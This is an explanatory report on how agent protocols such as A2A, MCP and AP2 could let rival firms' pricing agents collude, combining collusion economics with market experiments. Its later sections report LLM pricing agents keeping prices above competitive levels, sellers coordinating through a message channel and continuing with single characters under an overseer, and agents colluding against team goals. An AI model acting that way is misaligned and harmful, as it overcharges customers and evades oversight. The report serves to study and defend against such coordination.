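# Designing agent-to-agent communication protocols that resist harmful coordination

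## Agent protocols and the risk of collusion

An AI agent is a system that acts for a firm or a person, for example by quoting prices or buying, with little step-by-step supervision. An agent protocol is a set of rules for how such agents find each other, identify themselves and exchange messages. Firms adopt one mainly to save work. Without a common standard, engineers must write a separate connection for every pair of systems, so a retailer with forty suppliers may need forty connections. With a standard, each firm builds its side once and can then deal with any other firm that has done the same. Google, which launched the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025, said on the protocol's first anniversary that agents also need one because they have to converse and hand over long tasks, while conventional software interfaces are rigid.

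A protocol that lets a retailer's agent ask a delivery firm's agent for a price also lets the agents of rival delivery firms message each other. This makes collusion possible, which is coordination among rivals that keeps prices or other terms worse for customers than they would be under competition. In the familiar kind, people meet and agree on a price. Tacit collusion needs no agreement or direct communication. Firms sustain it by watching and responding to each other's moves, as when two petrol stations on the same road keep their prices up because each expects the other to match any cut. Both kinds are easier to sustain when firms can see what their rivals do, so ordinary market data can matter as much as an explicit proposal to fix prices. The data of most concern is competitively sensitive information, which is non-public data that helps a firm learn or predict a rival's strategic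 choices. Examples include the rival's prices for next month, its spare capacity and the discount it has promised to one large customer.

Suppose three delivery firms, A, B and C, compete to carry a retailer's 900 parcels a week. Each firm has a pricing agent that sends quotes privately to the retailer's buying agent. The buying agent gives the week's order to the lowest quote and splits it equally if the quotes tie. Delivering a parcel costs each firm €4, including a normal return on its vans, and the retailer could deliver one itself for €7. When the firms compete, quotes fall towards €4 and the retailer pays about €3,600 a week. If all three keep quoting €6, it pays €5,400, and each firm makes €600 on its 300 parcels. Every Monday, a data hub (a third party that collects data from rivals and sends results back) publishes a price index, which is the average of the three firms' quotes from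 the previous week. Both the retailer and the delivery firms read it.

### One exchange under the Agent2Agent protocol

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a client agent requests a task and a remote agent performs it. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) breaks an exchange into roughly five steps, and a request from the retailer's buying agent to firm A's pricing agent would follow much the same sequence.

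The buying agent first fetches A's agent card, a short machine-readable file at a fixed address on A's website. The card lists the agent's name and provider, the addresses where other agents can reach it, the login methods it accepts, and its skills, such as quoting for parcel delivery. The retailer can also find cards in a registry or enter them in advance. The skills matter commercially because other agents use them to decide where to send work. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) compares the example requests on a card to product copy.

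The retailer next obtains a credential from A outside the protocol, such as a key or access token, and its agent attaches it to every request to authenticate itself. The buying agent can then send a message. Each message carries an identifier, a role (client or agent) and one or more parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. Here the message might hold a list of postcodes and a request for a price on 900 parcels.

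A's agent can answer a simple question immediately. For anything longer, it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and defined states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". If some postcodes are missing, the agent sets the task to "input required" and requests them, and the buying agent replies within the same task. Rijo notes that A2A handles mid-task negotiation this way, so the two agents could negotiate the price without starting again.

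A's agent returns the quote, say €4.20 per parcel until Friday, as an artifact, the protocol's word for the output of a task. The buying agent can wait for it, check back at intervals, keep a live stream open or register an address to which A's agent posts updates. A's agent is opaque to the buying agent, which sees what it returns but not its costs, memory or reasoning. This protects A's business secrets, but it also means the retailer cannot tell whether A's agent based the €4.20 on its own costs or on something it learned about B.

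### Protocols for tools, payments and shopping

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources such as databases. According to Ghumare, MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Many systems use both. Rijo reports that the online advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab has reference buying and selling agents that use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversational queries. MCP matters for collusion because one data source can serve many firms. If the hub offered its price index as an MCP tool, the agents of A, B and C could all read the same figure on Monday morning without messaging each other.

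When an agent spends someone's money, the merchant and the bank need evidence that the person agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies this through "mandates", digitally signed records of what the buyer has authorised. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 60 organisations in payments and financial services supported AP2 by April 2026.

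The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers shopping up to and including checkout. An extension lets UCP purchases carry the same cryptographic evidence of consent as AP2. In the delivery example, a mandate would prove that the retailer had authorised its agent to pay A €4.20 per parcel. If A, B and C had agreed among themselves the week before to charge €6, a mandate would prove the retailer's authorisation of that price equally well.

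### Governance and adoption

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, that June. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025, and version 1.0 was released in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as a guarantee that no single vendor controls the standard. By November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

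Companies that compete in AI therefore write these rules together. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that rivals are working together on agent protocols and consider it essential for agents to be able to communicate. Cooperation on formats usually benefits customers. Neutral governance of a standard protects users from a dominant vendor, but it does not affect whether two delivery firms use the finished standard to discuss their prices.

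Estimates of how widely firms use A2A depend on what is counted. More than 150 organisations support it, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms, and A2A Protocol reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Declaring support takes little effort, however. The directory APIs.io, in *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers that publish an agent card, of which 258 conform to the version 1.0.0 specification. Dougherty (2026), a developer who recommends the protocol, conceded in September in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that it "continues to have low usage". Coverage can also be uneven within an industry. Lane (2026), in *Criteo Publishes A Docs Generated A2A Card*, found that the advertising technology firm Criteo publishes a card while its rivals The Trade Desk and Taboola do not. Markets in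 which every rival seller is reachable through A2A are probably still rare, and changing the rules is easier now than it will be once such markets are common.

### What the protocols check

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires checks of identity, permission and format. A remote agent must authenticate every request. The publisher of an agent card may also sign it so that a client can confirm who issued the card and that nobody has altered it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that Cisco started, goes further and argues that an agent should be able to prove cryptographically which organisation it represents and what it may do for a specific piece of work. Engineers at the data company Eon, writing in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, found that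 A2A does not carry the identity of the person asking. Firm B could know that a request came from firm A's pricing agent without knowing whether a sales manager at A had prompted it.

The permission check applies to every operation, and a request for a list of tasks must return only those the caller may see. This helps competition by keeping C's agent from reading the quotes that A sends to the retailer. However, the specification lets each operator decide who may see what. It also lets several clients follow the same task through live streams, which must all deliver the same events in the same order. If A gave B's agent access to its own quoting tasks, B could watch A's prices as they went out, and both firms would be complying with the protocol.

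Format checks cover things like required fields, file types and message size. A message schema is the fixed list of fields a message may contain and the values each may take. A2A's schema is strict for the envelope but places almost no limits on the contents. A part can hold free text or any structured data, and a metadata field accepts whatever labels and values the sender chooses. None of these checks examines what a message means commercially. The data formats also have no standard place to record that the two parties are competitors. The agent card has a field for the provider's organisation but none for its industry, and the role field on a message distinguishes only client from agent. The security guidance recommends monitoring for unusual patterns, but its examples are rapid task creation and excessive cancellations, which are signs of an attack on a server, not of rivals discussing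 prices.

Privacy lawyers and security researchers have also found gaps, but their remedies only partly address collusion. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* objects that agent cards have no fields for privacy and that nobody verifies what a remote agent's operator puts on one, so "it can lie with impunity". A signature solves part of this problem, because it shows who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. The article also notes that an agent may choose its counterpart only at the moment of use, which leaves the legal department no chance to vet it. A company lawyer who can tell a sales manager not to phone a competitor could not step in when an agent finds the competitor's card and opens a task within a second.

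Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, suggest seven improvements, including access tokens that expire within minutes, narrower permissions and a field that records the user's explicit consent before an agent shares sensitive data. These measures suit the danger the paper addresses, which is that payment details or identity documents reach unintended recipients. But in collusion, firm A wants to share its pricing plans, firm B wants to receive them, and the retailer harmed by it takes no part in the exchange. A consent field would only record that firm A had agreed. Strong authentication and encryption would even help the two firms, since each could be sure that the message was genuine and that no outsider had read it.

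A2A allows a possible remedy through extensions, which developers can use to add data or functions to the core protocol. An operator can mark an extension as required on its agent's card, and the agent must then return an error to any client that does not support it. An industry could in principle write an extension that requires every agent to declare the market it sells in and to use a restricted schema with other sellers in that market. Someone would still need to check the declarations, since they can be false.

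### Exchanges with customers and exchanges with rivals

In competition law, an exchange between a seller and its buyer is vertical, because the two are at different levels of the supply chain, and an exchange between rival sellers is horizontal. The words have different meanings in software, where A2A Protocol describes MCP as the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its own tools, and A2A as the horizontal layer, which connects agents to each other. The retailer's request to A for a quote is therefore horizontal in the software sense but vertical in competition law. From here on, both words have their competition-law meanings.

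Vertical exchanges have to contain sensitive information. A's quote of €4.20 is not public and would interest B, but the retailer cannot choose a carrier without it. In a horizontal exchange, A's agent might open a task with B's agent and send the message "we go to €6 on Monday". The two exchanges look the same technically, because each has a client, a remote agent, an agent card, a credential, a message and a reply.

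A rule barring rivals' agents from contacting each other would be too strict, because firms often have more than one relationship with each other. Suppose A wins the week's order and then two of its vans break down. It may pay B to carry 200 of the parcels, which makes B its supplier as well as its rival, and the two have to discuss price and capacity for that job. A2A is meant for handing work to another firm's agent, and here the retailer benefits because its parcels arrive on time.

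The same rule would also be too lax, because sensitive information can reach a rival through someone else. The buying agent might disclose A's offer of €4.20 to B in the hope of getting €4.10. This is ordinary bargaining and may save the retailer money, but it reveals A's price to B. The Monday index also passes on information indirectly, since each delivery firm receives a figure calculated from the others' quotes without contacting them. This is an example of information exchange, the general term for an arrangement in which rivals share data, directly or through a third party.

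The index also shows why the design problem is hard, since the same information can help customers, honest firms and colluding firms. The retailer can compare a quote of €4.60 with last week's average and ask for a better one, and a firm considering another van can judge whether prices in the area would pay for it. But if the three firms are trying to hold their quotes at €6, each can use the same average on Monday to check whether the other two kept to that price. Closing the index would remove both the retailer's benchmark and the firms' means of checking on each other, while publishing every quote by name would improve both. A protocol designer must keep as much as possible of what customers and honest planning need while removing what rivals need to coordinate. The designer's choices include which types of message agents may send and how freely they may word them, how far to combine firms'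 data, when and to whom to release the results, what rewards and penalties surround the exchange, and what records remain for an outsider to inspect.

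## How shared information helps firms collude

If firms A, B and C all quoted €6, they would share €1,800 a week on top of their normal return. Each could earn even more for a while by secretly quoting slightly less than the other two. A group of firms that wants to keep its price up must therefore agree on terms, detect deviations (secret departures from those terms, typically price cuts) and punish them. Each of these tasks requires different information.

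### Agreeing, detecting and punishing

To agree on terms, firms need to know what the others intend and which price would suit them all. The price is fairly obvious for the delivery firms, because they have the same costs and offer the same service, and the retailer will pay none of them more than €7. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that firms with standard technology and similar goods can work out a monopoly price even if they know little about each other's output. Agreement is harder when firms or customers differ. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that colluding firms usually need a whole structure of prices, because customers vary in how much they buy and how urgently they need it.

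Messages about future prices help firms collude. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that all expect rivals to match a price rise but do not know who will raise prices first or by how much. Prices rise in the model, but they stop short of the highest level the firms could sustain. In *The relative efficacy of price announcements and express communication for collusion*, Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) compared price announcements with free written messages in laboratory markets. When firms differed, announcements raised prices with little sign of coordination, whereas free written messages produced coordination on high prices in every market structure. The advantage of free written messages was larger when there were more firms and when the firms were less alike. That finding matters for a protocol like A2A, whose messages can carry any text.

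Detection relies on data about the prices rivals have already charged, the quantities they have sold and the customers they have won. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) uses the term "market observability" for how well firms can see such choices.

According to Ivaldi and colleagues, punishment works only if the deviating firm loses more than it gained and the other firms find it in their own interest to carry the punishment out. The simplest punishment is for everyone to go back to competing. A harsher kind targets the firm that deviated. In the European case Compagnie Maritime Belge, shipping lines were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with one company's vessels. A cartel can target a firm this way only if it knows who deviated and which customers to go after.

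Hearing the threat of punishment in advance also helps firms collude. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) reports an experiment in which credible threats to punish cheating, made before play, helped collusion more than any other message. Promises to collude helped too. When players had only a limited set of messages, they made no credible threats, even though the set allowed threats of punishment.

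### The condition for collusion among equal firms

Suppose n equal firms set prices repeatedly and see each other's prices after one period. At the collusive price they earn a total profit of π per period, so each earns π/n. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of €1 due next period. A firm that keeps to the collusive price for ever earns

(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

If it undercuts the others very slightly instead, it takes the whole market and earns almost π once. The others then respond by competing for good, which brings its profit down to zero. Keeping to the price is at least as good when π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to

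δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

For the three delivery firms, the threshold is 2/3. Each earns €600 a week at a quote of €6, while a firm that quotes €5.99 carries all 900 parcels and earns €1,791, almost as much as the €1,800 the three earn together at €6. With a discount factor of 0.6, the stream of €600 payments is worth €1,500 today, which is less than a firm would earn by cheating. At 0.9 the stream is worth €6,000, so the firm does better by keeping its quote at €6. With two firms the threshold would be 1/2, because each would have a larger share to protect and less to gain from taking the rest.

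This result depends on many assumptions. The three firms offer an identical service at a constant cost of €4 per parcel, and each has enough vans for the whole order. The retailer sends 900 parcels every week, always takes the lowest quote and splits the order if quotes tie. It does not bargain, delay orders or bring in a new carrier. The firms quote simultaneously once a week, all see every quote before the next round, and weigh future profits in the same way. They expect no fines and do not know of any final week. If any firm cuts its quote, all three quote €4 in every later round.

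Under these assumptions, patience is rarely an obstacle. An annual interest rate of 5 per cent implies a weekly discount factor of about 0.999, high enough to satisfy the condition with around a thousand firms. Collusion among a thousand delivery firms is still unlikely in practice. Firms may fail to agree, new competitors may enter, the market may have a foreseeable end, or a price cut may go unseen for some time, which raises the threshold. The condition also doesn't determine which price the firms will choose. The threshold is the same whether they quote €5 or €6, and quoting €4 every week is also stable. As Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge, theory explains which collusive outcomes could last but not how firms settle on one.

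### Secret price cuts

The least realistic assumption for many markets is that every firm sees every price. In the delivery example, the quotes are private, and A would not learn what B had offered without the hub's Monday index. Stigler treated the policing of a collusive agreement as a problem of information. He argued that a price cut is pointless unless it wins business, so rivals can look for signs of one in the movement of customers.

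But customers also move for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player suspects an unfair die. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when chance would suggest 15, proves little. Losing 400 out of 1,000 is much stronger evidence, even though the proportion is the same, because the first result is about one and a half standard deviations from what a fair die would give and the second is almost seven.

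Pooling data gives colluding firms more evidence for judging whether one of them is cheating. In Stigler's model, a firm becomes suspicious when it loses unusually many customers to one rival, which limits how many sales a price-cutter can safely gain. His example has ten sellers and 100 buyers, each buyer with a 90 per cent chance of staying with its usual supplier. A secret price-cutter could take business worth 5.4 per cent of its average sales from each rival without arousing suspicion, or about 50 per cent in total. If the nine rivals combined their information, the limit fell to about 29 per cent. Stigler warned that the pooled information becomes less reliable if the price-cutter belongs to the pool, a problem that matters for any data hub.

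The theory also predicts which customers will get secret discounts. A firm that offers a discount to 100 small buyers, each with a 1 per cent chance of revealing it to a rival, has a 63 per cent chance of being found out, so it will tend to reserve discounts for large buyers. Public authorities that open sealed bids in public and name every bidder get no secret discounts, because rivals see any cut at once. Stigler called this system "the ideal instrument" for detecting price-cutting. A hub that published every delivery firm's quote by name would stop a private retailer from getting secret discounts too. Buyers can also lose discounts by revealing them, so if A withdraws a low offer after the retailer tells B about it, the retailer will learn to keep such offers secret.

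In Stigler's data on eight steel products in 1939, average discounts from list prices ranged from 0.9 to 8.8 per cent and were larger where the prices buyers actually paid varied more. This fits the idea that poor information encourages price-cutting, but he conceded that his results did not strongly support the theory.

### Price wars that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how a cartel could deter cheating when demand is uncertain. Firms choose how much to produce, and they see the market price but not each other's output. They therefore cannot tell whether a low price means that a rival has produced too much or that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a trigger level, the firms compete for a fixed time. If the scheme works, no firm cheats, and every price war results from weak demand. The price wars are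 still necessary, because without them a firm could overproduce and blame weak demand for the low price.

Ivaldi and colleagues describe a version by the economist Jean Tirole in which two firms choose prices, and it extends easily to the three delivery firms. Suppose the hub is closed and each firm sees only its own orders. Each week, the retailer has nothing to send with probability µ. If A quotes €6 and gets no order, it cannot tell whether the retailer had no parcels or B undercut it. So after any week in which a firm gets no order, all three quote €4 for T weeks and then return to €6.

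Let V be the value to one firm of starting a collusive phase. Then

V = (1 − µ)(π/n + δV) + µδ^(T+1)V.

The first term covers a normal week, after which collusion continues, and the second a week without parcels, after which the firm must wait out a price war. Cheating does not pay if

δ(1 − δ^T)V ≥ π(n − 1)/n.

The left side is what a firm loses when a price war replaces collusion, and the right side is the extra profit from a successful price cut. Even with endless price wars, collusion requires δ(1 − µ) ≥ (n − 1)/n. Collusion among three firms therefore fails if the retailer has nothing to send in more than a third of weeks, however patient the firms are.

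With µ = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, a value chosen to keep the effects large enough to see, the shortest price war that deters cheating lasts eight weeks. On average, five weeks of collusion alternate with eight weeks of war, during which the retailer pays €4 per parcel. The scheme is worth about €2,370 to each firm, compared with €4,800 if the firms could tell an empty week from a price cut. Even if the firms are more patient, with δ = 0.999, the wars must still last six weeks, and each firm averages about €219 a week instead of €480.

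Now suppose the firms report their weekly sales accurately to the hub and the hub publishes them. If A, B and C all carried nothing, the retailer had no parcels and they can keep quoting €6. If B carried 900, B cut its price. In this simple case the industry total alone would show that someone had cheated. A week without parcels no longer sets off a price war, so the retailer loses the low prices it got from those wars. The condition for sustaining collusion becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − µ), which is about 0.71 for three firms when µ = 0.2. This is a little above the original 2/3 because some future weeks bring no parcels and so no profit. At δ = 0.9 the value of collusion to each firm roughly doubles.

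### Reports that nobody can verify

A dishonest firm could defeat this arrangement by lying. If B secretly took all 900 parcels, it could report zero, and A and C would conclude that the retailer had sent nothing. The lie works because B knows exactly what its rivals sold. Awaya and Krishna showed in 2016, for two firms that set prices, that unverifiable reports can still support collusion if a cheating firm cannot predict its rival's sales that accurately. They later extended the result to other repeated games.

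In an invented example, firms A and B each serve many small shops, and each is equally likely to have a good or a bad week. While both charge the collusive price, the same swings in demand affect them both, and their results match 95 per cent of the time. If B secretly cuts its price, A's chance of a bad week rises only from 50 to 60 per cent, and the two firms' results no longer move together. A learns very little from its own sales alone, because bad weeks are common anyway.

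The firms now agree to announce "good" or "bad" at the same moment each week, and to start a price war if the announcements differ. Honest firms will disagree in 5 per cent of weeks. If B has cheated, it must guess what A will announce, and its best guess, "bad", is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Cheating therefore makes a mismatch eight times as likely, but a bad week for A only 1.2 times as likely. A firm that has not cheated also has reason to tell the truth, because its own result is the best guide to what the other will announce. The announcements must be simultaneous because otherwise B could wait for A's and copy it.

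Awaya and Krishna's general result requires two conditions. Each firm's private information must be noisy, so that firms monitor each other poorly without communication, and the firms' signals must be strongly correlated when they cooperate but less so when they do not. For any high but fixed discount factor, there are then markets in which some equilibrium with communication is better for the firms than every equilibrium without it. This proves that such schemes can exist, but it does not show that firms will find them. In the example, both firms could also end up announcing "bad" every week, which would tell them nothing. Even so, a hub cannot make an exchange of sales figures safe just by not auditing them. Penn State's *Collaborative research communication cartels and collusion*, which describes a project on the subject, suggests limits such as exchanging sales figures yearly instead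 of quarterly.

### When shared data helps customers

Rivals can also use shared data without colluding. OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), which reviews both benefits and harms, explains that a firm with better information about total demand can choose its own output more accurately. Firms may then adjust their output by different amounts without any joint decision. The same information can help a delivery firm decide whether to add a van, or show an outsider that a market is worth entering.

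Entry makes collusion harder to sustain because an entrant reduces future profits whether or not anyone cheats. In a two-firm model by Ivaldi and colleagues, a competitor enters for one period with a given probability and charges the competitive price. Extending the model to n firms with an entry probability of e gives a minimum discount factor for collusion of (n − 1)/(n − e). If the delivery firms faced a 50% chance of such an entrant each week, the discount factor they needed would rise from 0.67 to 0.8. Shared data can only encourage entry if outsiders can see it.

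Whether existing customers gain depends first on what the firms choose. Suppose the three delivery firms serve many small shops and demand is equally likely to be low or high. In one version of the market they decide how many parcels to carry, and the price adjusts until shops want that number.[^]

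## What AI agents do in market experiments

The theory of repeated games explains when collusion can last, but not whether AI agents would start it. Researchers study that by letting agents set prices in simulated markets. Early experiments used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which prices earn the most. These programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, but they needed long and costly training, and competitors could exploit them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are already trained and can start setting prices from a page of written instructions.

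### Agents that see only prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a market in which two firms sell similar products and each lets its own agent set prices. In every period the agents set their prices, then see both prices and their own firm's sales. They cannot send messages, and nobody tells them how demand works or that the rival is also a computer. Each agent has written instructions, or a prompt, to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation.

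Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 and sets out the market in full. Each unit costs 1 to make. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. The competitive price is about 1.47, because if the two firms met only once, neither could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.93. Each firm earns about 22 per period at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price.

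Firms can collude fairly easily in this market. A firm that cuts its price from 1.93 to about 1.66 while its rival keeps its price unchanged earns 41, only a modest gain, because some customers still prefer the rival's product. If the rival then competes permanently, the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.39, compared with a threshold of 2/3 for the three delivery firms.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts for pricing agents. The profit prompt repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The price-cutting prompt encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran GPT-4, a model from 2023, 21 times with each prompt, for 300 periods per run. Over the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to higher prices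 than the price-cutting prompt, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Prompt wording that a company lawyer would consider harmless can therefore change the prices customers pay.

One explanation comes from the agents' written reasoning, which mentioned avoiding price wars more often with the profit prompt. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with ones that warned against a price war. When the agent chose again, it set substantially higher prices. Fear of retaliation also sustains collusion in theory. It remains unclear what in a model's training makes it wary of price wars.

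The agents had no message channel, but each saw its rival's exact price after every period, as if the hub in the delivery example published every firm's quote by name. A, B and C see only an average, so the experiment indicates what agents may do with full price data, but not what they would do with the Monday index.

In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that their results for GPT-4, now an old model, also hold for GPT-5.2. The results also hold when demand is noisy or unequal and when the two firms use different pricing algorithms, and the researchers found similar results in auctions.

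### A reproduction and three remedies

Garra used the same market and prompts with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompts had a similar effect, but prices were lower. With the profit prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs and above the monopoly level in about 5 per cent. With the price-cutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level, and prices ended above that level in only 29 per cent of runs.

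The reproduction also casts some doubt on whether stronger reactions to rivals kept prices high with the profit prompt. In the original, when the rival's price was higher by 1, the agent's next price was higher by about 0.10 with the profit prompt and 0.02 with the price-cutting prompt. Garra found the opposite pattern, with 0.08 for the profit prompt and 0.17 for the price-cutting prompt. However, the DeepSeek agents settled on their prices early, so much of Garra's data may come from a period when little was changing.

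Garra then tested three remedies, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and remedy:

- A warning in the prompt told agents that the market was monitored.
- A simulated regulator reduced the profits of firms that kept overcharging. It multiplied each firm's accumulated overcharge by a chance of detection, which depended on how far the market price exceeded the competitive level. Agents saw only their reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator.
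- A third seller joined the market and drew its prices at random from around the old competitive price.

In the table, the index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Each cell gives the figure for the profit prompt first, then the figure for the price-cutting prompt.

| Treatment | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.730 / 1.398 | 0.569 / −0.166 | 7 / 2 |
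| Warning | 1.582 / 1.453 | 0.242 / −0.044 | 6 / 4 |
| Simulated regulator | 1.508 / 1.432 | 0.080 / −0.091 | 3 / 2 |
| Third seller | 1.325 / 1.290 | −0.367 / −0.571 | 0 / 0 |

With the profit prompt, the warning more than halved the index, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs. The regulator brought prices close to the competitive level, and its deductions averaged only 4.7 per cent of gross profit in the last 50 periods. A real authority could not easily copy this regulator, because using its formula requires knowing the competitive price.

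Adding a third seller had the largest effect, which fits the theory that entry makes collusion harder. But an extra seller also lowers prices among firms that never collude. Garra allows for this by using a lower competitive price of about 1.38, but prices fell below that too. Ending collusion would not by itself push prices below the competitive level, so the agents may have priced poorly against a random rival.

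Seven runs is a small sample, and Garra calls the results exploratory. With the price-cutting prompt, the average price was slightly higher with the warning than without it, which may be due to chance. The difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant after the warning, but a gap of 0.13 remained, and a larger experiment might have confirmed it.

### More sellers and other models

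The number of sellers affects prices even when the sellers cannot talk. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents settled about 22 per cent above the competitive price. Three agents took longer to coordinate but reached 36 per cent. The markup fell to 11 per cent with four agents and 3 per cent with five. The rise from two sellers to three is surprising, since collusion should be harder with more firms. It may be partly because the competitive price, the base for the percentages, is usually lower with three sellers. Either way, a market with three sellers, like the delivery example, is not obviously safe.

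Differences between agents made collusion harder. Prices were lower when one agent was less patient than the other, and a language model could not sustain coordination with a Q-learning program. Some models also compete more than others. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes a pricing experiment with human sellers, some of whom could ask a chatbot for advice. The researchers also had language models play against copies of themselves. Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind the chatbot, colluded the least and set lower prices than human sellers without advice. Tests of one model may therefore reveal little about a market that runs on another.

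### Giving sellers a message channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compares markets with and without a message channel between sellers. Five selling agents and five buying agents trade metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent can post one offer per round, visible to everyone, and when a bid meets an asking price, the trade takes place at the midpoint of the two. With the channel on, each seller can also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt does not suggest using the channel to collude.

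The table gives the results with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the price. The first five rows use GPT-4.1. The last three compare sellers' models, with buyers drawn from both models, so they are not directly comparable with the rows above.

| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Channel | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
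| Channel and oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Channel and pressure | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Channel, oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers | $91.44 (89.57–93.22) | $603 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers | $88.63 (86.33–90.97) | $536 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers | $89.37 (87.82–90.97) | $638 |

The average trade price was $2.81, or about 3 per cent, higher with the channel, though the intervals overlap after only ten sessions with the channel and ten without. Other evidence of coordination is stronger. Sellers with the channel set higher asking prices, which also moved closer together. Another language model, which read the sellers' private reasoning but not their messages, also found more signs of coordination when they had the channel.

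Sellers nevertheless earned less with the channel. A seller's profit on each trade is the price minus $80, so the averages imply roughly 43 trades with the channel and 79 without it, out of a possible 150. High asking prices seem to have blocked trades that would have benefited both sides. By these estimates, buyers were hurt more by the lost trades than by the higher price. The profit estimates are imprecise, however, and the interval for sessions without a channel runs from $385 to $919.

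Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it lies halfway between cost and value. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade. So a price above $90 is not by itself evidence of collusion, and the comparisons between conditions are more informative.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the channel. Sellers using GPT-4.1 coordinated more and traded at prices $2.81 higher than sellers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compromised more readily with buyers. The intervals again overlap. Groups of sellers using different models earned the most, so mixing models did not remove their market power.

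An overseer agent read the sellers' messages, and the prompt included a warning that colluding sellers would lose their licences. After a clear case of collusion, all sellers' messages were limited to five characters. Prices fell to about the level seen when sellers had no messaging channel, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the warning, the monitoring and the character limit. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single characters, such as a downward arrow.

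The pressure was a message in the name of the company's chief executive, telling sellers that management tracked the average price of their trades and would decommission them if their margins were poor. This raised the price by $5.74, about twice the effect of the channel, and under this pressure oversight made almost no difference. The pressure may not have increased collusion, though, since a seller acting alone would also hold out for a higher price to avoid being decommissioned. The result is still a problem for protocol designers, because firms give such instructions in private and rules about messages between firms would not cover them.

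Agrawal and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who also found that sellers settled on higher prices when they could communicate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two simulations in which pricing agents could communicate and were not told to collude. In one, three agents tried out prices until one began to lead increases and the others followed. In the other, the agents agreed from the start to fix prices. These case studies show that a communication channel can lead to an open cartel, but they don't measure how often this happens.

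### Plans that agents do not carry out

Agents that discuss collusion do not always collude. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that share out software tasks, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings, where every agent is supposed to maximise one team score. Collusion here means that some members coordinate at the team's expense, a broader meaning than collusion between rival sellers.

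The main measure is the loss to the common objective. Let F be the team score, x* the team's choices in normal operation, and x′ its choices when a group follows its own plan while the others act as before. The group is colluding by at least Δ if

F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ.

A second measure shows who benefits. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have had by changing only its own choice. The group's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus that of its members. If two agents secretly reserve the easiest tasks and average 1 point of regret, while the others average 6, the group's advantage is 5 points.

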